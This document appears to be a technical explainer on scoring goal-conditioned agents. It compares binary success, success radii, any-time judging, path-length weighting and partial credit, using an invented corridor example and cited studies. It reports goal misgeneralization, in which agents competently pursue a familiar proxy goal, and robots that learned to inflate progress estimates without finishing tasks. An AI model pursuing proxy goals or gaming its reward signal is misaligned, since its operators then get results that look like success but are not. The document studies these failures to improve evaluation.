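# Measuring Whether Goal-Conditioned Agents Reach the Commanded Goal: Binary Success, Partial Credit, Distance and Confusion Matrices

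## Commanded goals, default goals and two kinds of failure

A goal-conditioned agent is a learned controller, for a robot, game character or piece of software, that takes a goal as an input alongside its observations. Engineers write its policy, the rule that picks the next action, as π(a | s, g), which is the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. The goal may be a set of coordinates, an image of the desired scene, or an instruction in plain language. Changing the goal should change what the agent does, so that one trained network can perform many tasks.

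Each attempt is an episode, which runs from a start state until the agent stops or time runs out. The commanded goal is the goal the agent is given for that episode. Researchers mostly grade agents by how often they reach the commanded goal, and sometimes by partial credit, remaining distance or a table of where the agents ended up. These measures can give very different results for the same behaviour. The differences matter most for commands that training never included, because an agent can then fail either by being unable to reach the commanded goal or by competently going to another goal that it knows from training.

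### Training goals and held-out goals

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, traces the formal idea of a goal to Kaelbling (1993) and Schaul et al. (2015). It defines a goal by a vector that the policy can take as input, a reward function that gives each state a number, and a continuation function that sets the timescale for achieving the goal. For physical goals, the reward is often a distance test. A known function φ maps each state to the goal it achieves (for a walking robot, φ might keep the position and drop the joint angles), and the agent has met the commanded goal g when φ(s) lies within a threshold δ of g, called the success radius. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) defines its reward with this kind of mapping and threshold.

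In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The training program picks a goal at the start of each episode, and the agent receives a reward only if it reaches that goal. Most early attempts fail. Hindsight relabelling makes use of these failures by storing the episode as though a state the agent did reach had been the goal. If the agent set out for the door but ended at the window, the episode becomes an example of how to reach the window.

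A held-out goal is used only for evaluation and never commanded during training. Relabelling blurs this distinction a little, because a place the agent reached may have served as a relabelled training goal even though nobody commanded it. In a typical test, from *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training goals came from one quadrant of a robot's workspace, with both offsets between 0 and r, while test goals came from the whole workspace, with offsets between −r and r. Both learning methods did worse than when training had covered the whole workspace. About a quarter of the test goals still fall in the trained quadrant, so the average probably understates the drop on unfamiliar goals. The average also doesn't show where the agents went when they missed the goal.

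### Default-goal collapse

Giving a network a goal input does not guarantee that its actions depend on that input. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) identified one reason why they may not in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. They studied I(A; G | S), the conditional mutual information between action and goal, which measures how much knowing the goal helps predict the next action once the state is known. It helps a lot when the goal is nearby but may help very little when the goal is distant. If the task is to pick up and place three objects, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so a picture of that arrangement hardly narrows down which object to pick up first. Zhou and colleagues proved that under standard hindsight relabelling this information never rises as the relabelled goals get further away. As it shrinks, a policy trained by imitation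 approaches the average behaviour in its data for the current state, whatever the command is.

If that average behaviour leads to a particular goal, the agent has a default goal, which it pursues even when commanded to reach another. The default goal is usually one that was frequent in training. In default-goal collapse, an agent keeps pursuing a default goal when given different commands. A similar failure occurs in robotics. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that map camera images and an instruction to motor actions, often carry out a scene's training task when given a different instruction.

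An agent can easily learn a default goal when training commands one goal far more often than others. If 98 of every 100 training episodes command the same goal, an agent that ignores the command and always pursues that goal succeeds in 98% of training, and only the other two episodes train it to do otherwise. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for agents with a proxy goal, one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in nearly all training levels. If the share of levels where the two goals diverge is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, training can end on a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In their mazes, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Standard training on randomly drawn levels kept producing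 mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, placing the cheese outside the dish in 1% of levels was enough to prevent mice from pursuing the dish instead. The mice received no commands, so applying this to goal-conditioned agents is an analogy, but the same arithmetic applies.

The order of training goals can matter as well as their frequency. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one coloured shape and then, in a second stage of equal length, another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. These agents took no command either, but someone looking for an agent's default goal should probably consider both the early training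 goals and the common ones.

### Goal misgeneralization

Default-goal collapse is a form of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

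Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition, under which a policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths look more like those of an agent pursuing some goal than those of a mechanism without one. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and a 0.0674 probability for a policy that got stuck after its start had moved. The calculation needs a list of every goal the agent might have, and they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) that the definition also has no formal threshold for "low reward".

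Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If it isn't, they call the result a capability failure. Their running example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, which was goal misgeneralization.

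The two definitions can differ on the episodes of interest here, in which an agent receives a held-out goal and walks straight to a familiar one. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as misgeneralization if the reward is low. To apply Shah and colleagues' definition, one must also know whether the agent could have reached the held-out goal, which can't be determined from the episode. Their provisional test is whether a little extra tuning would make the agent good at the task, which requires another experiment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise defines goal misgeneralization in terms of robust capability at the wrong goal, so the failure is more than a lack of capability. For grading episodes, it is better to start with where the agent went, which anyone can observe, than with what it could have done.

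### Why a success rate mixes them up

An agent that gets stuck and an agent that goes to the wrong goal both score zero on binary success. Zhou and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to tell weak goal conditioning from task difficulty on standard goal-reaching benchmarks, because distant goals are harder to reach and training on them also weakens the policy's dependence on the goal. To hold difficulty fixed, they used a planner with perfect knowledge of the task to give each policy a series of subgoals, always the same short distance ahead. Policies trained by imitation still did far worse at these easy subgoals if their training goals had been distant, and policies trained by reinforcement learning showed a smaller drop. So some failures that could be mistaken for task difficulty on a standard benchmark come from how the policy learned to use its goal input.

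Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied the problem in an 8×8 grid. Twenty agents that differed only in their random seed had a mean success rate of 0.44, ranging from 0.26 to 0.67. Because the grid is small and the trained policy is deterministic, Dash could follow the path from every start to its end for every goal. Each path ends at the goal, at another cell where the agent stays put, or in a loop. A loop looks like an inability to reach the goal. If paths from all over the grid end at the same wrong cell, that cell is at least a candidate for a default goal, but confirming this would require finding that the agent also stops there under other commands.

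Successes can also mislead, by suggesting that an agent has partly learned a goal. In a later experiment with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up coins that happened to lie on its way. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels with the coin moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference. When the standard agent missed a coin, it kept going right.

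### What an episode record must hold

Nobody can recover any of this from a log that contains only successes and failures. To compute the scores, the evaluator needs six things from each episode:

- The command, as the agent received it before its first action. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) keeps this original goal separate from the other goal-related quantities in training. A log of relabelled goals would be useless for grading, because relabelling picks goals that the agent did reach.
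- The start state. Without it there is no telling how much ground the agent covered, or whether an unfamiliar start caused the trouble.
- The path. An agent can pass through the commanded goal and keep going.
- The end state itself, as coordinates or object positions, and not just a verdict on it.
- The stop signal, which shows whether the agent declared itself finished or the clock ran out. Some of Dash's paths could lead to the goal and still count as failures, because the time limit came first.
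- Every goal condition that the agent met, for all the goals in the environment, and when it met them.

The last entry gives the reached goal, which is the goal, if any, whose success condition holds when the episode ends. Brown and Young kept a similar record. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and noted which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. They used this record to fit a single preference score per object, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Counting only successes at one chosen object would not have shown that the agent's preferences were this consistent.

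### A corridor with five goals

In an invented example for comparing the scores, an agent stands at 0 m in a straight corridor. It was trained on two goals, D at +10 m, which was commanded often, and E at −8 m, which was commanded rarely. The testers command three held-out goals: A at +12 m, B at +6 m and C at −10 m. The success radius is 1 m. D is 2 m from A, and E is 2 m from C, so an agent that stops at either training goal is near a held-out goal but outside its success radius.

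Three agents take the test. The default-seeker always stops at D. The nearest-familiar agent stops at the training goal closest to the commanded one. The short-stopper heads for the commanded goal but stops 60% of the way there. Each agent walks in a straight line and signals that it has finished when it stops.

| Commanded goal | Default-seeker stops at | Nearest-familiar agent stops at | Short-stopper stops at |
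| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (+12 m) | +10 m (D) | +10 m (D) | +7.2 m |
| B (+6 m) | +10 m (D) | +10 m (D) | +3.6 m |
| C (−10 m) | +10 m (D) | −8 m (E) | −6 m |

The default-seeker is the clearest example of default-goal collapse. The nearest-familiar agent responds to the command, since it turns left for C, but it goes only to familiar places. Under A and B its episodes are identical to the default-seeker's, so a test without C could not distinguish the two agents. The short-stopper is the example of inability, because it always starts in the right direction but never reaches the goal.

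B needs care because it lies on the way to D. Under command B, both the default-seeker and the nearest-familiar agent walk through the stretch from +5 to +7 m, where B's condition holds, and then continue to D.

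## Binary success and the rules that decide it

Binary success is a score of 1 if the agent meets the commanded goal's condition and 0 otherwise. The evaluator still has to choose how close counts as reaching the goal, when to judge, and which episodes to average over. For example, the default-seeker passes B and stops at D, so whether it reached B depends on whether the evaluator checks as it passes B or after it stops.

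For a goal with a location, the score of one episode is

S = 1 if d(x, g) ≤ δ, and S = 0 otherwise,

where x is the agent's position at the moment of judgement, d is a distance and δ is the success radius. The success rate is the mean of S over the N test episodes.

### How close is close enough

Researchers have not agreed on a radius. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), a working group that tried to standardise navigation research, suggested a default of twice the agent's body width, or 0.4 m for their simulated agents. Tests of agents that follow written route instructions typically allow 3 m, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). Because the radius varies between benchmarks, an agent in *HarnessVLN* (2026) succeeded on a route-following benchmark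 after ending 2.39 m from the goal but failed on an object-finding benchmark after stopping 2.15 m from it. In *GaussFly* (2026), agents had to reach the exact goal location in simulation but only had to come within 0.5 m of it on the real robot, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

An agent can reach the right goal and still be scored as a failure if the success radius is tight. In one episode of *Ask to Evolve* (2026), the agent was told to find a bookcase with diamond-shaped compartments. It found the bookcase but stopped 0.73 m from the target location, on a benchmark that allows 0.25 m. In every failure recorded in those experiments, the agent found the right target but stopped in a poor position.

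Success also depends on how distance is measured. Anderson and colleagues recommended using the shortest path the agent could travel, because an agent behind a wall may be close to the goal in a straight line and still have a long way to go. This distance can also serve as a graded score. Some benchmarks use straight-line distance with a safeguard. For example, *OpenFrontier* (2026) quotes the rule in Habitat, a widely used simulator, that the agent must stop within 1 m of an object of the right category, at a spot from which it could see the object by turning or by looking up or down.

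### The moment of judgement

The working group's first recommendation was to give the agent a special action, DONE, that ends the episode, and to judge the agent's position at that moment. Some earlier tests had ended the episode and counted it as a success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues objected that an agent could then succeed by reaching the goal by chance, without recognizing it. Under their rule, an agent that never uses DONE fails, however close it gets to the goal.

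Other evaluators judge the agent by where it is when the episode ends, even if it ran out of time. This choice can change the score considerably. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on 50 navigation episodes and found a success rate of 52% by final position. The rate drops to 36% if success also requires a stop signal that the surrounding software accepted. In the eight successes that only the first rule counts, the agent used up its actions inside the 3 m radius, once while 0.68 m from the goal and still issuing a command to move forward. The software had its own checks on stopping, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

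The most lenient rule is any-time success, which navigation researchers call oracle success. It gives a 1 if the agent was inside the radius at any step t of the episode:

S = 1 if min over t of d(xₜ, g) ≤ δ, and S = 0 otherwise.

### The corridor under four rules

The following table gives each corridor agent's successes out of three at both the example's 1 m radius and the 3 m radius common in route-following tests.

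| Agent | 1 m, at the stop | 1 m, any time | 3 m, at the stop | 3 m, any time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default-seeker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nearest-familiar agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Short-stopper | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When success is judged where the agent stops, with a 1 m radius, all three agents fail every time. Under any-time judging, the default-seeker and the nearest-familiar agent succeed on B because they pass it on the way to D. The short-stopper still fails every time, although it is the only agent that always heads for the commanded goal. Any-time success can therefore rank an agent that ignores the command above one that follows it but stops short. The size of the error depends on which goals lie on the way to the default. CoinRun agents similarly collected coins that lay on their route to the end of the level.

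Widening the radius also gives credit for stopping at familiar goals. Once δ reaches 2 m, stopping at D counts as reaching A, and stopping at E counts as reaching C. With a 3 m radius and any-time judging, the nearest-familiar agent gets a perfect score without ever stopping at a commanded location. To avoid this, the radius should be smaller than the distance between any held-out goal and its nearest training goal. Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting results over a range of radii as a supplement. In the corridor, the nearest-familiar agent's score when judged at the stop would jump from 0 to 2 as the radius reached 2 m, which is the distance between the familiar and held-out goals. A jump like that is a good reason to check where the agent stopped.

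Ending the episode at the first success makes the problem harder to detect. In *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026), the benchmark's own success check runs in the background and can end the episode without any signal from the agent. In the corridor, such a check would stop the default-seeker at +5 m under command B. The log would show that the agent ended at B, and even a full record of its path would not show that it was heading for D, because the episode would end before it walked there.

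### Any-time success is still in use

Two robotics papers from 2026 count an episode as a success if the agent reaches the goal at any step, even if it later leaves it. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained robot arms using a video-language model's estimates of progress as the only reward. They counted an episode as a success even if the robot lifted an object and then dropped it. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, used the same rule to test whether one trained model could serve seven different definitions of success, such as the position of a cube or the pose of the gripper. Both papers justify the rule by convention. Schroeder and colleagues cite earlier work on reinforcement learning for robot arms, and Vélez García and colleagues cite standard practice for tasks with sparse rewards.

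Precedent isn't a strong reason to use any-time judging, but the rule does suit some tasks. One of Schroeder and colleagues' real-robot tasks was to touch a strawberry, and a robot that touches it at any point has followed the instruction. Another was to push a can to a cube, and the task description requires the can to end up within 1 cm of the cube. Any-time judging would suit a task like that poorly, because the user cares about the final arrangement. *World-Env* (2025) describes a robot policy that put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet as instructed, then failed because it did not stop. That attempt would pass under any-time judging but fail if judged at the end of the episode.

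Many robot policies can't signal that they have finished, so evaluators can't judge them at a stop signal. That might be a better defence of judging them without one, but developers can add the signal. *Echo* (2026) adds a stop signal and a failure signal to the outputs of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so the evaluator knows when to judge.

### Reaching the goal and stopping elsewhere

A large gap between any-time success and success at the stop can have more than one cause. The 2026 navigation survey treats it as a sign that the agent has trouble learning when to stop, but the default-seeker also produces a gap because it passes B while heading for D, where it stops.

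*Stopwatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines such gaps in a task where an agent must find an object of a named category in an unfamiliar building and stop within 0.25 m of a place from which it is clearly visible. The main test used categories that had never been goals in training, and compared the paper's own system, StopWatch, with an earlier one, LightNav-0, on 2,309 episodes. LightNav-0 came within 0.25 m of such a place in 75.7% of episodes and StopWatch in 77.4%, so the two are almost equal on any-time success. At the stop, LightNav-0 succeeded in 60.8% and StopWatch in 69.6%. Most of this difference between the systems came from episodes in which the agent reached the goal and then stopped somewhere else, which happened in 10.3% of episodes for LightNav-0 and 3.6% (82 episodes) for StopWatch. In one episode, LightNav-0 came within 0.25 m of a flower vase at step 40, turned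 away, and stopped 7.4 m from it at step 280.

To find out why agents do this, Liu and colleagues trained a simpler policy twice. The first version chose its actions using camera images and its own past actions. The second also received, before each action, a correct description of which objects were in view and how far away the goal was. The table shows the results of 3,000 episodes with each version.

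| Outcome | Images only | With correct descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Reached the goal, stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Reached the goal, ran out of time | 536 | 139 |
| Never reached the goal, stopped anyway | 507 | 0 |
| Never reached the goal, ran out of time | 205 | 182 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the images-only policy searches well but often doesn't recognise that it has arrived. That is probably right for most of these failures, since all 690 wrong stops disappeared once the policy had the descriptions. But the experiment doesn't rule out default goals. Each training demonstration contained a single stop, always at a familiar category, so a policy could easily learn to stop at familiar things. The second copy was also trained with the descriptions throughout, so it may have learned to use its goal input differently. The outcome counts also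 don't record what the agent stopped at, so a stop at a familiar object and a stop in an empty hallway both count as wrong stops.

A single episode can be just as ambiguous. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), the model entered the success radius, then stopped 12.3 m from the goal after reporting a fire extinguisher beside a doorway. It completed the same task in two other runs, so it seems more likely that the model misidentified a landmark than that it has a fixed preference for the place where it stopped.

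Any-time success can understate what better stopping could achieve, because an agent that stops too early never finishes its path. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports that 8.5% of episodes ended elsewhere after the agent had been within 3 m of the goal at one of its decisions. In another 34.0%, the agent stopped without having been that close at any decision. Replacing the agent's stopping rule with a perfect one in one trained model raised success from 53.6% to 72.5%. That gain of 18.9 points is far more than the 8.5 points that any-time judging would recover from agents that overshot.

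All of this assumes the benchmark checks the right condition for the goal. Liu and colleagues found that the official scoring failed agents for stopping at a couch because the scene's labels called it a sofa. They merged equivalent names and removed 23% of the episodes after a manual audit for missing or wrong labels. The hand-written search program that had produced the training demonstrations succeeded in 72% of episodes under the official rule and 96% under the corrected one. An evaluator who looked only at the official failures could have mistaken many correct stops for drift to another goal.

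### Averages and path length

An average over goals can hide which goals the agent reaches. Vélez García and colleagues' standard protocol tests each agent on five goals, with 20 attempts at each, at three points late in training. An agent that always reaches one goal and never the others would score 20%, the same as one that reaches each goal a fifth of the time. If the test goals include the default goal, an agent can score well without using the instruction.

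Evaluators should therefore at least report familiar and held-out goals separately. On the corrected version of Liu and colleagues' main benchmark, an older system, DAgRL, succeeded in 60.7% of episodes with familiar goal categories and 26.0% with new ones. Pooling the two sets would give about 42%, which is far from the rate for either. LightNav-0's success rate dropped only from 67.4% to 60.8%.

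Anderson and colleagues' preferred summary combines success with efficiency. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where Sᵢ is binary success in episode i, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds every time but walks twice the necessary distance has an SPL of 0.5, the same as an agent that takes the shortest path but succeeds only half the time. A failed episode contributes zero wherever the agent ended up, so SPL adds nothing about drift.

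SPL can also be unfair to agents that have to search. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main results because the shortest path assumes the agent already knows where the object is. When they replaced ℓᵢ with the distance their search program travelled, StopWatch's score on new categories rose from 36.5% to 50.7% with no change in its behaviour.

### The case for binary success

With a stop signal and a tight radius, binary success is hard to inflate. The corridor agents got no credit for stopping near a held-out goal or setting off in the right direction. Binary success can also serve as a check on softer measures. When Schroeder and colleagues trained robots on progress estimates from general-purpose models such as GPT-5, the robots often learned to produce high estimates without completing the task. These failures became clear when the robots were scored on the simulator's success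 conditions, which they had never trained on.

Binary success is also usually close to what the user wants. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) sets tasks in which an agent may have to visit several places in order and then claim completion. It reports that Gemini reached the first required stop in 70.0% of tasks and a model called Sol in 67.8%. After reaching that stop, Gemini failed in 43.3% of all tasks and Sol in 23.9%, so Gemini fully succeeded in about 27% and Sol in about 44%. Someone who needed the whole job done would choose Sol, even though Gemini reached the first stop more often. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports full success beside a score for partial progress for much the same reason. A system with a high partial score but little full success completes pieces of tasks but rarely whole ones.

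A score of 0 or 1 carries very little information. Two policies in *RoboEval* (2025) had similar success rates at packing a box (54% and 48%, each with a margin of error of 14 points), but one moved its arm 1.7 m on average and the other 4.6 m. Binary scoring loses even more detail about failures. *RoboJev* (2026), an automated judge of robot videos, gives the same negative verdict to a dropped object, an unfinished attempt and a robot that performed the wrong task.

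## Partial credit for completed stages

Partial credit distinguishes between failures by giving a score between 0 and 1 for the parts of the task that the agent completed. This only works for tasks with more than one stage. The corridor agents have only one thing to do, but a robot told to put a tomato in a pan has to reach the tomato, grip it, lift it, carry it and let go in the right place, and it can fail at any of those stages.

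*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for partial credit: a policy that completes 90% of a task is clearly better than one that stays frozen, yet both have a success rate of 0%. This argument holds when both policies are attempting the commanded task. If one is competently doing a different task, its partial-credit score depends on how the evaluator divided the commanded task into parts.

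### Conditions, stages and intentions

The simplest method is to count goal conditions. Goal-condition recall (GCR) is

GCR = (goal conditions satisfied) / (goal conditions required).

If a robot must put an apple and a slice of bread in a bowl, and only the bread ends up there, it has met one of two conditions and scores 1/2. The order of its actions doesn't affect the score.

A staged rubric lists the steps in order. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, used one to compare robot systems on eight tabletop tasks with a real arm, with ten attempts per system and task. Their rubric for putting a banana on a plate has five stages, worth one point each:

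- The gripper is above the banana.
- The gripper holds the banana securely.
- The robot has lifted the banana clear of the table.
- The gripper is above the plate with the banana in it.
- The robot has released the banana, which lies entirely within the plate.

They report normalized task progression, a measure from *RoboEval*, alongside GCR and the success rate. It is the share of these stages that the robot completed. In six of the eight tasks, GCR and task progression are identical for every system in the main comparison. They differ when a robot can do the parts of a task in any order. On the apple-and-bread task, Code as Policies, an earlier system in which a language model writes the robot's program, succeeded in 10% of attempts, with a GCR of 0.59 and a task progression of 0.47. Under a strictly ordered rubric, a robot can get no credit for placing the bread if it never dealt with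 the apple, so GCR is fairer when the order is irrelevant. The ordered rubric is better when one step has to come first, such as removing a cloth that covers the object.

*VLABench* (2024), a simulated benchmark for robots that follow language instructions, combines the choice of objects with the completion of steps. Its progress score is

PS = α · n/N + (1 − α) · m/M,

where N is the number of target objects and receptacles, n is the number the robot selected correctly, M is the number of sub-steps in the task, and m is the number it completed. The default value of α is 0.2, so choosing correctly is worth a fifth of the score and carrying out the steps is worth the rest. The benchmark treats a 0/1 score as suitable for testing simple skills but too coarse for testing generalization. Its test of unfamiliar objects is also a test of held-out goals. In the fruit-picking task, for example, training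 covers fruits such as apples and bananas, and the test asks for kiwis, mangos or lemons.

Later papers that use the benchmark don't all report the same scores. *When to Switch* (2026) reports a success rate for full completion and a progress score for partial completion. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026) and *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026) report an intention score and a progress score. Judging by their names, these two scores seem to make the same division between choosing the right thing and completing the steps. Reporting them separately is useful because a robot that handles the wrong object skilfully should score low on intention but may score high on progress, and a single weighted average would hide that difference.

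*VLABench* makes a similar distinction when it tests vision-language models that write a plan for the robot. It scores recall separately for the skills in the plan, their parameters, and the two together. If the command is "put the tomato in the pan", a plan to pick up the apple and place it in the pan has the right skills but one wrong parameter.

An average progress score, like an average success rate, can hide a drop on held-out goals. The headline progress score in *When to Switch* averages five test tracks, only one of which changes the object categories.

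### Faster comparisons between policies

Real-robot trials are slow, so many papers compare policies on 10 to 60 trials. Snyder and colleagues asked how much sooner partial credit would let an evaluator tell two policies apart. They built a sequential test, which lets the evaluator check the evidence after every pair of trials and stop once there is enough.

The evidence starts at 1. The evaluator runs each policy once, scores both runs and multiplies the evidence by

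1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets before seeing the pair. The evidence grows when the new policy scores higher and shrinks when it scores lower. The evaluator declares the new policy better if the evidence reaches 1/α*, where α* is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. With a 5% risk, the threshold is 20.

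Checking after every trial does not inflate the risk of a false alarm here, although it normally would. If the new policy is no better on average, the expected value of each multiplier is at most 1, so the evidence is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many times the evaluator looks. The argument requires independent trials under unchanging conditions and a score with fixed upper and lower limits.

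The formula also shows why partial credit can help. When both policies fail, their binary scores are 0 and 0 and the multiplier is 1, so the evaluator learns nothing from the two robot runs. If one policy got three quarters of the way and the other a quarter, partial credit would count the difference as evidence that the first policy is better.

Snyder and colleagues tested the method on existing data from over 4,500 real-robot trials and 2,000 simulated ones. The central comparison was between a policy pretrained broadly and then tuned on the task and a policy trained from scratch on a single task. It covered five simulated tasks and five real ones, each with six to eight equally weighted stages. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies. If the test reached no decision on a task, the total includes the maximum number of trials allowed for that task.

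| Setting | Fixed number of trials | Sequential test, binary success | Sequential test, partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

In simulation, the new test with partial credit needed 70% fewer trials than the fixed number, and just over 50% fewer than the best sequential test for binary scores. On the real robot, it needed about 43% and 24% fewer. For two of the real tasks, cutting an apple and clearing up litter, it reached a decision after 29 and 36 trials per policy, while the binary tests still hadn't reached one after 50.

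The comparison with a fixed number of trials depends on that number, and Snyder and colleagues describe their choice of 50 per policy and task on the real robot as arbitrary. The comparison between binary scores and partial credit is more informative. When given partial credit, an older sequential test did about as well as theirs, using 604 trials in simulation and 260 on the real robot, so the finer scores seem to account for most of the gain. But the setting favoured partial credit, because a policy that has learned only one task has no other training task to drift to, and its progress is very likely to be progress on the commanded task.

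### Where partial credit added little

Finer scores add very little on some tasks. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write and revise control programs for simulated robots, with about 28,000 trials over nine tasks. They logged a partial-credit score for five of the tasks but left it out of all their reported results because it "adds little to per-object success".

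In Tool Hanging, where the robot hangs a wrench on a hook, an average score well above zero can reflect almost no progress. The goal has three conditions: the wrench's ring surrounds the hook, the two are pressing against each other, and the wrench is nearly still. An untouched wrench is still, so it already meets one of the three conditions. The score was exactly 1/3 in 80% of episodes.

Only cable routing gained any resolution from partial credit. For plugging in a USB-C connector, only 3% of scores were strictly between 0 and 1. The gear task's partial credit could only be 0 or 1. For packing two syringes into a disposal box, partial credit was the share of syringes in the box, which per-object success already measures.

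Per-object success is itself a kind of partial credit, which weakens this evidence against partial credit. In 43% of the final test episodes for syringe packing, the robot placed exactly one of the two syringes, which a single 0 or 1 per episode would not have shown. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found little value in dividing the task more finely than by object.

Their cable task also gives no points for doing nothing. The score is the lower of the share of release conditions met and the share of position conditions met. An untouched cable meets both release conditions, since it is nearly still and no gripper is near it, but it scores 0 because it meets none of the conditions about where it lies.

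A second challenge comes from *RoboEval*, which tested six policies on eight two-armed tasks and compared how much each measure varied between policies, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the policies' scores divided by their mean). Success rate varied most, with a coefficient of at least 1.0 in every condition, followed by task progress. Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim that partial credit separates policies faster.

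The two findings are compatible because the coefficient of variation measures something different from what matters for a statistical test. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it rises when the mean is low, and success rates are usually lower than progress scores. In the box-packing task, the six success rates have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, while the progress scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. The standard deviations are fairly similar, but the coefficient of variation is about 1.1 for success and 0.57 for progress.

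The coefficient also ignores how much each policy's score varies from trial to trial. On box packing, the Diffusion policy succeeded in 4% of trials and GR00T in none, with margins of error of 9 and 7 points, so the success rates don't show which policy is better. Their progress scores were 0.27 and 0.07, with margins of 0.06 and 0.03, so the ranges don't overlap. *RoboEval* also shows where failures occur, which a success rate can't do. GR00T made no measurable progress in 66% of its box-packing episodes, whereas another policy, ACT, failed at several stages of gripping and closing.

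High progress without success is harder to interpret. In the tray-lifting task, three policies that never succeeded still scored between 35% and 48%. They may have learned a good part of the task, or the early stages may be easy to complete.

### Whose progress does a stage measure?

Suppose the command is "put the tomato in the pan", and there is also an apple on the table. The evaluator divides the task into four stages: touch, lift, carry over the pan and release inside. One robot, the apple-mover, has the apple as its default goal and puts it in the pan. Another, the tomato-toucher, touches the tomato but can't lift it. The apple-mover corresponds to the corridor's default-seeker, and the tomato-toucher resembles the short-stopper.

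A stage is goal-neutral if any object can satisfy it, and goal-specific if only the commanded object can. If the first three stages are goal-neutral and only the last requires the tomato, the apple-mover scores 3/4 and the tomato-toucher 1/4. If every stage requires the tomato, the apple-mover scores 0 and the tomato-toucher still scores 1/4, so the ranking reverses although neither robot's behaviour has changed.

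The *VLABench* formula has the same weakness. Suppose that touching an object counts as selecting it, and carrying something over a receptacle counts as selecting that receptacle. The targets are the tomato and the pan. The apple-mover selects the pan but the wrong object, and the tomato-toucher selects the tomato but never gets to the pan, so each makes one correct selection out of two.

| Score | Apple-mover | Tomato-toucher |
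| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary success | 0 | 0 |
| Four stages, first three accept any object | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Four stages, all name the tomato | 0 | 0.25 |
| *VLABench* formula, first three steps accept any object | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| *VLABench* formula, all steps name the tomato | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Making the steps goal-specific fixes the ranking more reliably than raising the selection weight α. Both robots earn α/2 for selection, so with neutral steps the apple-mover stays ahead for every α below 1. If the selection term counted only the object to be moved, the apple-mover would get 0 for it and the tomato-toucher would get 1, making their total scores 0.75(1 − α) and α + 0.25(1 − α). The apple-mover would still lead by 0.60 to 0.40 at the default weight of 0.2, and would fall behind only when α exceeded 1/3.

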